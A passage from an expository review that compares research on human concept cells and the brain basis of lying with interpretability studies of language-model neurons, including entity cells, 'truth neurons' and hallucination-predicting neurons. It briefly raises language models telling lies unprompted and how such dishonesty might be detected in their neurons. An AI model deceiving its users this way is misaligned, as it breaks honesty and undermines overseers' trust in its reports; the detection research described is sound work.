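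The estimate also assumes that all neurons are equally selective, which later data contradict. Magyar (2015), in *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity*, gives response counts for 1,194 hippocampal neurons, each tested on about 97 pictures. The last column below shows how the same total number of responses would be distributed if every neuron responded to the same fraction of pictures.

| Pictures a neuron responded to | Neurons recorded | Neurons expected if all were equally selective |
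|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 15 | fewer than 1 |

The recordings contain too many silent neurons, and too many that respond to several pictures, for all the neurons to be equally selective. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, fitted the hippocampal data well by assuming two groups, with 7% of neurons each responding to 2.6% of things and the other 93% each responding to only 0.1%. If a person knows 20,000 things, a neuron in the small group would respond to 520 of them and a neuron in the large group to 20. The neurons that researchers notice are therefore far from typical.

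Magyar later replaced the two groups with a continuous range, which fitted all four brain regions in the data. Hippocampal neurons responded to an average of 0.16% of things, or about 32 out of 20,000. If the fitted curve holds at values too low to test directly, more than half of hippocampal neurons would respond to less than one thing in 20,000. Some of those might be dedicated cells, but they might equally have no role in recognising things. The sampling argument therefore shows that most responsive neurons are not dedicated to one thing, but it can't rule out dedicated cells among the silent ones.

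Artificial neurons make this problem easier, since a researcher can test one on millions of inputs.

### The localist reply

Defenders of localist codes accept that a dedicated cell may respond to many things, and they have tested how many to expect. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes an experiment by Bowers, Gubian and others on a model of reading that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. They recorded from its units as if they were neurons. At settings that let the model identify words correctly, each unit responded to about 50 words. The unit for DOG, for instance, responded most strongly to DOG but also to LOG, FOG and JOG.

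Fifty words out of 30,000 is 0.17%, almost the same as Magyar's average for the hippocampus, so a neuron that responds to dozens of things could still be a localist unit. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because Gubian and colleagues counted responses above baseline, while Waydo and colleagues, for their stricter estimate, counted only responses at least five standard deviations above it. Even so, the experiment shows that counting responses can't by itself rule out a localist code.

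Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) answered Bowers's original article with a commentary called *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. As the title suggests, researchers can measure how sparse a code is without first deciding whether to call it localist. But a measure of sparseness leaves out which things a neuron responds to. In the reading model, the extra words that activate a unit all look like the unit's own word. If a real neuron's extra responses have nothing in common with its strongest response, the localist explanation is much less convincing.

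### Concept cells as pointers

Quian Quiroga doesn't consider concept cells to be grandmother cells, but he thinks each one has a clear meaning. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe them as a sparse set of pointers. On this account, knowledge of what a friend looks and sounds like is distributed across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. A small group of concept cells in the hippocampus stands for the friend without storing those details. If you meet the friend in a café, the cells for the friend and the café become linked, and activating them later brings back the details stored elsewhere.

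This would explain why the other things a concept cell responds to are often linked by personal experience more than by category. One neuron responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Another responded to pictures of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* Neurons can also acquire such associations within hours, after a researcher pairs a picture that triggers them with one that does not.

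Brain damage gives more direct evidence about where the knowledge is. After surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, a patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of events, yet he performed about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. Semantic dementia, which damages a region further forward in the temporal lobe, has nearly the opposite effect. People with it lose their knowledge of what things are but keep their memory for events relatively well. In Lettvin's story, removing the mother cells destroyed Portnoy's concept of his mother. H.M.'s case suggests that removing concept cells would mainly affect memories of events involving her.

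Arruda and Quian Quiroga also reject two rival findings. One study reported that neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala respond to visual features that similar faces share, and another reported that some hippocampal neurons represent whole episodes. They object that the study of faces showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold for counting a response, so many could be false positives. The study of episodes compared learning with recall in a single trial, and the patients may have thought of the same person both times. These are good reasons for doubt, but repeating the experiments with more trials would be more convincing.

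### Separate cells for content and context

If concept cells are pointers, they should respond to the same thing whatever task a person is using it for. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues tested this on 3,109 neurons in 16 patients in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026). For each session, they chose four pictures that had triggered selective responses in a screening earlier that day. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". The patient then saw two of the pictures and chose the one that better answered the question.

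The firing of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and the question made no detectable difference to 524 of them. One of the 524 fired to a biscuit whichever question came first. Two hundred neurons, including 73 of the 597, depended on the question. One of these fired to any picture, but only when the question was "Older?". Fifty neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a train when the question was about brightness. That is more than the three or so expected by chance, but under 2% of the total.

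The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the picture from the activity of the picture neurons. It was right 99.5% of the time on questions it had not been trained on, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier trained to identify the question from the question neurons was right 76% of the time on new pictures, compared with 20% for guessing.

These results are good evidence of invariance across tasks, but weaker evidence that each neuron stands for only one thing. Bausch and colleagues used only four pictures per session, and chose them because neurons had seemed to respond to just one of the four. A neuron that responded to the biscuit and to 50 things outside the set would have looked the same as one that responded only to the biscuit.

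The experiment also shows how a code can be both selective and distributed. Biscuit neurons and size-question neurons can together represent "comparing the biscuit by size", so no single neuron has to represent it. The letter units in McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model work the same way.

How the brain links the two kinds of neuron is less certain. In pairs recorded from the same side of the brain, picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus, tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. The pattern appeared during the experiment and persisted afterwards, as if the brain had learned the association. The evidence comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the effect was statistically significant in only two of the patients.

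### Neurons that respond to unrelated words

The strongest recent evidence against dedicated cells comes from people listening to stories. Yan, Hayden and their colleagues recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who were listening to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a total of 7,346 words in 47 minutes (Yan and Hayden, 2026, *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*).

To find out what each neuron responded to, the researchers fitted an encoding model, a formula that predicts a neuron's firing from the meaning of the word. They represented the meanings with vectors from GPT-2, an early language model whose vectors for related words are usually close together. They analysed only nouns.

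The team then divided the population's activity into 13 modules, each a weighted combination of neurons, and compared the meanings of the words that scored highest on each. If a module represented a single topic, its top words should be close in meaning. This was true of only one module. In eight, the top words were no closer than randomly chosen words, and in the other four they were further apart.

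The modules don't by themselves show that single neurons respond to unrelated words, because a module that combined a dog cell with a bridge cell would give the same result. But Yan and Hayden also examined the top nouns for each neuron separately, and again found that they tended to be further apart in meaning than expected by chance. They conclude that the neurons are polysemantic, and compare this with the superposition that researchers have proposed in AI models.

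The neurons' preferences also changed from story to story in all 15 patients, and the time between stories did not explain the change. The relations between words were more stable. For each pair of stories, the researchers measured how much the population's response to each noun that appeared in both differed from its response to every other such noun. These differences correlated across stories at 0.206 on average, compared with almost exactly zero for mismatched words. The correlation is reliable but small, since differences in one story predict only about 4% of the variation in another. Noise in short recordings would lower the correlation, so the true stability may be greater.

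A study of bilingual patients by some of the same researchers supports the idea that meaning depends on the population of neurons. According to Baylor College of Medicine, where the researchers work, the hippocampus preserved the relations among concepts but did not seem to rely on cells that matched words one to one between languages.

### What remains disputed

Several of these results depend on the encoding model. The patients heard 47 minutes of speech, but the researchers used the model to predict each neuron's responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. The fitting method also tends to give a little weight to many aspects of meaning, which could make a selective neuron look broadly tuned. Yan and Hayden checked this with a second method that forces most weights to zero, and their results held. Both methods still assume that firing follows the kinds of meaning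 GPT-2 represents, so a neuron that fired only to the patient's sister might not fit either one.

To compare the real neurons with concept cells, the team simulated concept cells with the range of selectivity that Waydo and colleagues had estimated, then ran the same analyses on them. Unlike the real neurons, the simulated cells did not reproduce GPT-2's relations between words. But in Waydo and colleagues' model, a neuron is equally likely to respond to any item, whereas real concept cells often respond to associated items, such as Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. Simulated cells with realistic associations might have reproduced some of GPT-2's relations.

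The two lines of research also measure selectivity differently. Waydo and colleagues counted only strong responses. Yan and Hayden used a measure by Edmund Rolls and Alessandro Treves that takes all of a neuron's firing into account, a common form of which is

selectivity = 1 − (average firing rate)² / average of (firing rate)²

Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second in response to one word and once a second in response to each of 99 others. By the first method, it responds to 1% of words, which makes it look like a concept cell. By the second method, its selectivity is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the average of 0.37 that Yan and Hayden found. Magyar and Collins warned in 2014 that this kind of measure can mostly reflect variation in weak responses, so a moderate score is not good evidence against concept cells. This weakness doesn't explain away the new results, though, because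 the scattered meanings of the top words don't depend on the measure.

### How both findings can hold

Yan and Hayden don't think their results refute concept cells. They suggest that both kinds of response lie on a continuum, and that the task affects which kind researchers see. In a screening session, patients look at one familiar person or thing at a time, and researchers follow up the neurons that respond. In a story, thousands of words go by quickly and few of them refer to anyone the patient knows, so a Jennifer Aniston neuron wouldn't be expected to fire strongly unless someone mentioned her.

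The difference between pictures and words can't be the whole explanation. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings from 4,917 neurons made while patients looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. A classifier trained on the neurons' combined activity could identify the category of pictures it had not been trained on. Researchers using pictures can therefore find distributed information about meaning in the same brain region where others find concept cells.

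Another possibility is that the two findings differ because the brain uses a distributed code to follow a story and a few selective cells to remember who and what was involved in an event. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) supports a link between sparse coding and memory, as it reports evidence of sparse coding only for items that people later remembered and that had raised neurons' firing when first presented. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports that after patients learned a story, the concept neurons for the things in it became active again during deep sleep, but not in the order of the story.

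The same neurons might fire strongly to one familiar person and weakly, in changing patterns, to many ordinary words. Bausch and colleagues used only pictures, and Yan and Hayden used only stories, so neither team could test this. A direct test would use pictures to find a patient's concept cells, then record the same cells while the patient listened to stories, some of which mentioned the people in the pictures.

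## The search for honesty in the human brain

Concept cells stand for people, places and things. Honesty is harder to look for because it is a relation between what a person says and what that person believes, so researchers can't evoke it by showing a picture. They have to get people to lie, then look for brain activity that accompanies lies but not honest answers. Most have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. Some of the interest is practical, as Farah (2014) counts at least three attempts since 2010 to introduce fMRI lie detection as evidence in US courts.

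### Regions that are more active during lies

In *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021) pooled 45 fMRI studies of deception. The studies had reported the coordinates of 977 points where activity was higher in a deceptive condition than in an honest one. Meier and colleagues blurred each point into a cloud, to allow for uncertainty about its location, and looked for places where clouds from different studies overlapped more than they would by chance.

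They found seven such places. Two are in the left and right insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and two are in the left and right supramarginal gyrus, further back. One is near the top of the frontal lobe, close to the midline. The last two are on the outer side of the frontal lobe, in or near the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), the region that most stimulation studies of honesty have targeted. The abstract calls them "medial", but their coordinates are 40 and 48 millimetres from the midline.

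Meier and colleagues report 2,836 subjects in their analysis, but the samples they list add up to about 1,070 people, so the total seems to include people once for each comparison they took part in. In 26 of the 45 studies, the experimenters told participants when to lie, and only ten relied entirely on lies that participants chose to tell. Eight fitted neither description, including one in which participants evaluated other people's lies.

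The regions are also active in many tasks that don't involve lying. When Meier and colleagues compared their results with a large database of other brain imaging experiments, they found that the region near the top of the frontal lobe was strongly associated with attention, working memory and pressing buttons. The right insula was associated with attention and pain. An earlier meta-analysis by Christ and colleagues had linked 10 of its 13 deception-related regions to working memory, holding back a response or switching between tasks.

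This overlap is not surprising. A person who lies about where they were last night has to remember the truth, avoid saying it and make up something plausible. Naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green takes similar effort but involves no lying.

Meier and colleagues suggest that the supramarginal gyrus is the key region for deception, partly because it had no strong association with other kinds of task in the database. This is weak evidence, because a missing association doesn't show that a region is specific to lying. They also cite studies that link the same area to working memory and to reasoning about other people's thoughts.

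Concluding that someone is lying because a "lying region" is active is an example of reverse inference. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* explains that such an inference is strictly valid only if the region is active in no other circumstances. Otherwise it is a matter of probability. Suppose that a region becomes active during 80% of lies and 60% of honest answers, and that half of all answers are lies. If the region is active, the chance that the person is lying is

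(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The region responds reliably to lies, but it isn't selective.

### Separating lies from selfish choices

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested selectivity directly by having 33 participants play two games in the scanner. In both games, the participant saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner couldn't see the amounts and chose between the two divisions after reading a message from the participant.

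In the deception game, the message was a claim that could be true or false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game it was a request, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". Participants could therefore get the larger share by lying in the deception game and by being openly selfish in the control game. They recommended the option that favoured themselves 54.6% of the time when this required a lie and 61.9% when it did not, so the need to lie deterred some participants.

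The researchers trained a classifier on whole-brain activity from the deception game. When given two average images of a new person's brain activity, one from lies and one from honest messages, it told them apart 78.8% of the time. When applied to the control game, the same classifier told selfish messages from generous ones 69.7% of the time, and the difference between the two accuracies was small enough to be due to chance. It could not distinguish lies from selfish messages. Much of the apparent signal of lying therefore came from something the two games shared, such as self-interest.

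Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the shared part. If b is the list of weights the classifier gives to each point in the brain, and c describes how activity at each point varies with selfishness in the control game, the correction in its simplest form is

corrected b = b − [(b·c) / (c·c)] c

Suppose there are only two points, the classifier gives them weights of 3 and 1, and selfishness raises activity equally at both, so c is (1, 1). Then b·c is 4 and c·c is 2, so the corrected weights are 1 and −1. An equal rise at both points now leaves the score unchanged.

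The corrected classifier distinguished lies from selfish requests only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.533 for single messages. Even this small signal may not be specific to lying, since a false message might also cause guilt or require more care than a request.

After the correction, activity in a visual area at the back of the brain no longer predicted lies, but activity in the superior frontal gyrus, which includes one of Meier and colleagues' seven places, still did. When Lee and colleagues tried the simpler method of leaving out every region with a strong selfishness signal, they lost much of their ability to predict lies. The signals for selfishness and lying therefore appear to be mixed in the same regions. This counts against a distinct honesty region large enough to show up on a scan, but it doesn't rule out specialised neurons, because fMRI can't separate neighbouring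 cells.

A lie detector would also have to give consistent results for the same person. Meier and colleagues cite an average correlation of only about 0.4 between repeated fMRI measurements of the same task.

### Choosing to lie

Someone who lies because an experimenter asked them to is following instructions. They gain nothing from the lie, harm nobody and don't have to decide whether to tell it. Lies that researchers ask a language model to tell differ in a similar way from lies it tells unprompted.

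Studies of lies that people choose to tell cast doubt on the idea that lying always takes more effort than telling the truth. Shuster and Levy (2020), in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, had 28 people send messages that could earn them money at a partner's expense. On average, lying took participants about as long as telling the truth (2.88 seconds against 2.86), but they were generally slower at whichever they did less often. The more often people lied, the less extra time their lies took (a correlation of −0.8). A lie detector that measured effort would therefore tend to misclassify habitual liars' honest answers as lies.

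*Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making* (Dupont, Santangelo and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in brain activity during a card game. Lying for personal gain raised activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and raised it further when the opponent might find out. More manipulative players showed less activity there when they told these risky lies, and more when they told the truth at their own expense. These correlations come from only 15 people, and truthful answers were faster overall in this game. If the pattern holds, the activity that accompanies a lie depends on who is lying and what they could lose, so it fails the test of invariance.

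Shuster and Levy also found that activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex varied with how much the participant could gain by lying, while activity in the right temporoparietal junction, near the back of the brain, varied with how much the partner would lose from the lie. A region that tracks the money at stake can help predict a lie without representing whether the message is true.

People can also deceive by telling the truth. In *Deceptive but Not Honest Manipulative Actions Are Associated with Increased Interaction* (Kireev, Korotkov and colleagues, 2017), 24 people told a computer opponent which way an arrow pointed. They earned money if the computer believed a false claim or doubted a true one, so telling the truth could be a bluff. A region at the front of the left middle frontal gyrus was active for both kinds of claim, but its activity was more closely linked to activity in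 the left inferior frontal gyrus during false claims than during true ones. If honesty means saying what one believes, a truthful bluff is honest, although the speaker hopes to mislead. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* suggests that earlier studies may have found no specific pattern for telling the truth because they mixed such bluffs with sincere statements.

### Stimulation and brain damage

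Researchers have also changed people's brain activity to see how this affects lying. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp and makes neurons near one of them more likely to fire. Researchers compare it with a sham version, in which the current stops after a few seconds.

In *Modulation of Untruthful Responses with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* (2013), Fecteau, Boggio and colleagues tested 36 students in three groups of 12. One group received current that raised activity in the right DLPFC and lowered it in the left, the second received the reverse, and the third sham stimulation. The students then answered questions about themselves, truthfully or falsely as instructed. The figures below show how many milliseconds longer a lie took than a true answer.

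| Kind of lie | Sham | Right side raised | Left side raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the day's activities | 449 | 185 | 358 |
| Memorised beforehand | 166 | 10 | 6 |
| Made up on the spot | 143 | 80 | 25 |

Stimulation made lying relatively quicker, but the results varied with the side of the brain and the kind of lie. Raising activity on the right had a statistically significant effect for lies about the day's activities, while raising it on the left had a significant effect for lies made up on the spot. For memorised lies, raising activity on either side had a significant effect. The experiment measured how easily people lied on request, so it can't show whether stimulation would change their willingness to lie.

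Willingness was what Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017) studied in *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*. Their 145 participants rolled a die and reported the result, with a 50% chance of winning 9 Swiss francs on each roll. If people lie about a fraction c of their losing rolls, the share of wins they report should be

reported wins = 0.5 + 0.5c

Chicago Booth Review's *Can Brain Stimulation Make Someone More Honest?* (2017) reports that the sham group claimed wins on 68% of rolls, a cheating rate of 37%. Participants who received stimulation to raise activity in the right DLPFC claimed wins on 58%, a cheating rate of 15%. The article describes the cheating rates as shares of all responses, but by the formula they are shares of losing rolls.

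The effect was large but limited. In a second experiment with 156 people, stimulation made no difference to cheating that benefited someone else. About 8% of participants cheated at every opportunity, and according to the University of Zurich's *Brain stimulation influences honest behavior*, stimulation did not change their number. If the current had increased honesty in general, it should have affected these cases too. The researchers think stimulation affects how people weigh honesty against their own gain. They found no effect on choices about financial risk or delayed rewards, which makes a general change in self-control less likely.

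Brain damage provides evidence in the other direction. *Damage to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects tradeoffs between honesty and self-interest* (Zhu et al., 2014) reports on people with damage to the DLPFC, mostly on the left. In games where a lie could earn them money, concern for honesty influenced these patients less than it did other participants. When honesty was not at stake, they shared money with strangers about as generously as the others. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a nearby region, did not have the same effect on honesty.

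The lesions and the die-rolling experiment are good evidence that the DLPFC influences whether people are honest, but they are not evidence that honesty is stored there. Fecteau and colleagues found that raising activity in the right DLPFC made people lie more quickly, while Maréchal and colleagues found that it made people lie less. Both results make sense if the region helps people act on a goal when something else competes with it. The goal was to lie as instructed in the first experiment and to be honest despite the money in the second.

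Other stimulation studies are less encouraging. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports that earlier tDCS research on deception produced "contradictory results and negligible effects". It also cites an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right inferior frontal sulcus, near the DLPFC, and found no change in how quickly or accurately people lied.

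Stimulation also seems to matter outside the DLPFC. *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception* reports that in one condition, 74% of people who received stimulation to raise activity in that region deceived at least once, compared with 94% after sham stimulation. In the other condition the figures were 77% and 94%, which the paper reports as no effect because the difference among its groups was not statistically significant. But the two results are nearly the same, and with about 30 people in each group, the study can't show that stimulation works in one condition and not the other.

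### Neurons that track false beliefs

None of these methods can show what a single neuron does. The closest evidence comes from *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, in which Jamali and colleagues (2021) recorded from neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes. Participants heard short stories and answered questions about what a character believed. In a typical story of this kind, Tom leaves a room, someone moves a jar while he is away, and Tom still believes the jar is where he last saw it. Across many stories, the activity of some neurons predicted whether the character's belief was true or false.

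This is evidence that single human neurons can carry information about something as abstract as whether a belief is false. A liar could use that information, since deceiving Tom about the jar requires keeping track of what he thinks. But Tom is being honest if he says where he mistakenly thinks the jar is. A neuron that represented honesty would have to respond to whether speakers' words match their own beliefs, and the participants in this experiment had no reason to say anything they disbelieved.

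## The case for single neurons

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model at once and change the activity of any they choose, which they can't do in a human brain. Several teams have used this access to look for neurons that each stand for one thing, and have had the most success with particular people and places. Others have reported neurons linked to truth and falsehood, but the evidence that these neurons stand for either is weaker.

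### Cells for Obama and Paris

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report the best evidence so far for a localist code in a language model. Borrowing the idea of grandmother cells, they looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that each respond to one person, place or other named thing.

To find a cell for Donald Trump, they gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

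stability = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

so that a neuron scores highly if its response to the name is both strong and consistent. A neuron with z-scores of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a stability of 121. One with z-scores of 4 and 20 has a slightly higher mean, 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so its stability is only 18. The top-ranked neuron is the candidate cell.

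The score doesn't show that a neuron is selective, because it leaves out the neuron's responses to other people. It is also noisy, because Yona and colleagues used two prompts for each entity, and among about half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal z-scores by chance. The case for entity cells therefore depends on what happened when the researchers changed the neurons' activity.

They did this for 200 well-known entities, and got the clearest results in Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B. To suppress a cell, they multiplied its activation by a number that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, suppressing the Obama cell cut a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression impaired recall of the matching entity without making the model break down.

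The surgeon in Lettvin's joke intervened more mildly by removing cells, which is like multiplying their activations by 0. Multiplying by −3 reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its strength, which could block facts that the model would otherwise have reached by another route. The result shows that the Obama cell has a strong and specific influence, but it may overstate how much the model depends on the cell.

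The researchers also tested whether activating one cell was enough for the model to retrieve facts about an entity. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the position of X, they inserted the average activations for all the entities, then set one cell to a value based on its response to the missing name. A trial succeeded if the model's five most likely next tokens included the start of a correct answer. On 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included, activating the missing entity's cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. Inserting the average alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did activating a different entity's cell.

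This is strong evidence of sufficiency, although the setting was artificial. For each entity, the team tried nine activation strengths, up to 200 times the cell's normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this could make the results look better than using a fixed strength would. A cell's effect at very strong activation may also differ from its effect when the model reads an ordinary sentence.

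The top neuron for an entity usually stayed the same when its name was written differently. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full name shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. When the researchers repeated the search on a version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions, they found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

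Some neurons ranked first for more than one entity. One did so for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. They resemble the concept cells that fire to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. The Madrid neuron passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so the model seems to use it for both. This counts against the reading Bowers might offer, that the neuron codes for the city and merely responds to the club. A third neuron ranked first for Troy and Helen of Troy but passed the test only for Troy, which fits Bowers's distinction better. However, each pair of names ends in the same word, and the researchers recorded at the last token of the name, so these neurons may partly detect that word.

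The effects were weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, entities that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also harmed recall about the comparison entity. Whether a model has usable entity cells therefore seems to depend on how its developers built and trained it.

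In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the cells are in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues think that each one gives later layers access to facts spread across the network, which is very similar to Quian Quiroga's account of concept cells as pointers. Even in this model, they don't claim that one neuron contains all the model's information about Obama.

Honesty probably doesn't work quite this way. A name is in the prompt, so a neuron in an early layer can detect it before the model has retrieved any facts. But to detect a lie, a neuron would need information about both the answer the model represents as true and the answer it is about to give.

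### Small groups with narrow jobs

Single neurons can also have specific roles within small groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. Unlike Yona and colleagues, they did not decide beforehand what the neurons should stand for.

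One of the groups they found, six neurons in six different layers, makes the model prefer words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average. When the researchers instead removed the roughly 86,000 other MLP neurons in the same layers, keeping these six and four more that matter for many kinds of prompt, the average change was only 0.08. The group is also selective, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency ended in "an".

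Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues describe the neurons as casting redundant votes. This redundancy fits a localist code, since Page allowed for several copies of each unit.

Other groups of neurons detect plurals, close brackets, copy names from earlier in a text, or add and multiply. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. These results show that at least some individual neurons in a language model are untangled enough to be worth studying.

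But small groups explain only some of what a model does. Even with groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. The tasks they describe are also much narrower than honesty. Choosing a word after "an" depends on a simple pattern in the text, whereas whether a sentence is honest can depend on which model produced it.

### Truth neurons

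Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, searched directly for neurons that represent truth. They used TruthfulQA, 790 questions designed to draw out false answers, including common misconceptions and myths. They showed each model a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order, and asked it to reply with a letter.

The search had four steps:

1. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, so that missing knowledge wouldn't confuse the results.
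2. For each question, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the probability of each answer.
3. They filtered out neurons that contributed little, or that contributed on too few questions.
4. They checked the remaining neurons statistically on questions they had not used to choose them.

For the second step they used a method called integrated gradients. It moves a neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline value to its actual value. At each step it measures the slope, which is how fast the answer's probability is changing as the activation changes. Then

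attribution = (actual activation − baseline activation) × average slope

If a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 2 and the average slope is 0.03, its attribution is 0.06. A neuron could have a high attribution for both the correct and the incorrect answer because it helps the model answer questions of this type at all. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the attribution for the incorrect answer from that for the correct one. A neuron with 0.06 for the correct answer and −0.02 for the incorrect one gets a difference of 0.08.

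A neuron passed the filter if its score exceeded a set percentage of the highest score for a question on at least 40% of questions. The researchers chose neurons using half the questions, then tested on the other half whether each neuron's average difference was above zero, because choosing and testing neurons on the same data would make chance patterns look real.

Finally, they set the chosen neurons' activations to zero and measured accuracy again. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons.

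| Model | Truth neurons | Normal accuracy | Random neurons suppressed | Truth neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67% | 65.91% | 58.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55% | 55.47% | 49.90% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76% | 51.42% | 49.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15% | 62.10% | 43.31% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.06% | 58.46% | 50.04% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89% | 61.85% | 49.35% |

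Suppressing the truth neurons lowered accuracy in every model, while suppressing random neurons made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing just 37 truth neurons lowered accuracy by nearly 19 percentage points.

It is less clear that they represent truth. On two-choice questions, a model that knew the answers and lied every time would score close to 0%, while one that had forgotten everything would be guessing and score about 50%. Four of the six models ended up within a percentage point of 50%, as one would expect if suppression had damaged their knowledge, their ability to compare two answers, or their ability to match an answer to its letter. The experiment can show very little about OLMo-2-7B, which scored 50.76% before suppression.

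Llama-3.1-8B is more interesting because its accuracy fell to 43%, and guessing on 790 questions would rarely produce a score that far below 50%. The model may have begun to favour the tempting false answers, but it may also have sometimes failed to reply with a valid letter.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on two other sets of questions. On TriviaQA, all six models became less accurate, by between 0.6 and 11.3 percentage points, which is some evidence of invariance. On MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OLMo-2-7B fell from 50.81% to 28.13%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It lost less than 2 points on the questions about truth, so this looks more like general damage than the loss of a mechanism for truthfulness.

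Keeping only correctly answered questions creates a further problem, because the true answer is then always the one the model gives. A neuron that strengthens whichever answer the model is about to give would pass every step of the search, even if it had nothing to do with truth. To distinguish such neurons from ones that track truth, researchers could test the neurons on questions the model gets wrong, or ask the model to answer falsely.

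Splitting the data doesn't remove all the bias either. Li and colleagues adjusted the filter by hand for each model until suppression noticeably changed performance but still left the model able to follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% to 25%. Because they chose each set of neurons partly on the condition that suppressing it lowered accuracy, the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the set is special.

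Truth neurons partly meet two of the four tests, necessity for answering questions correctly and invariance across subjects. Their selectivity is doubtful, and their sufficiency is untested because the researchers only suppressed the neurons. The experiment did not test honesty, because it gave the models no incentive to output anything they represented as false.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

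Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that contribute more when a model is wrong. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. They then measured how much of its layer's output each neuron supplied while the model was writing the answer:

contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the layer's output vector

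Next, they trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was a hallucination. They used sparse logistic regression, which looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

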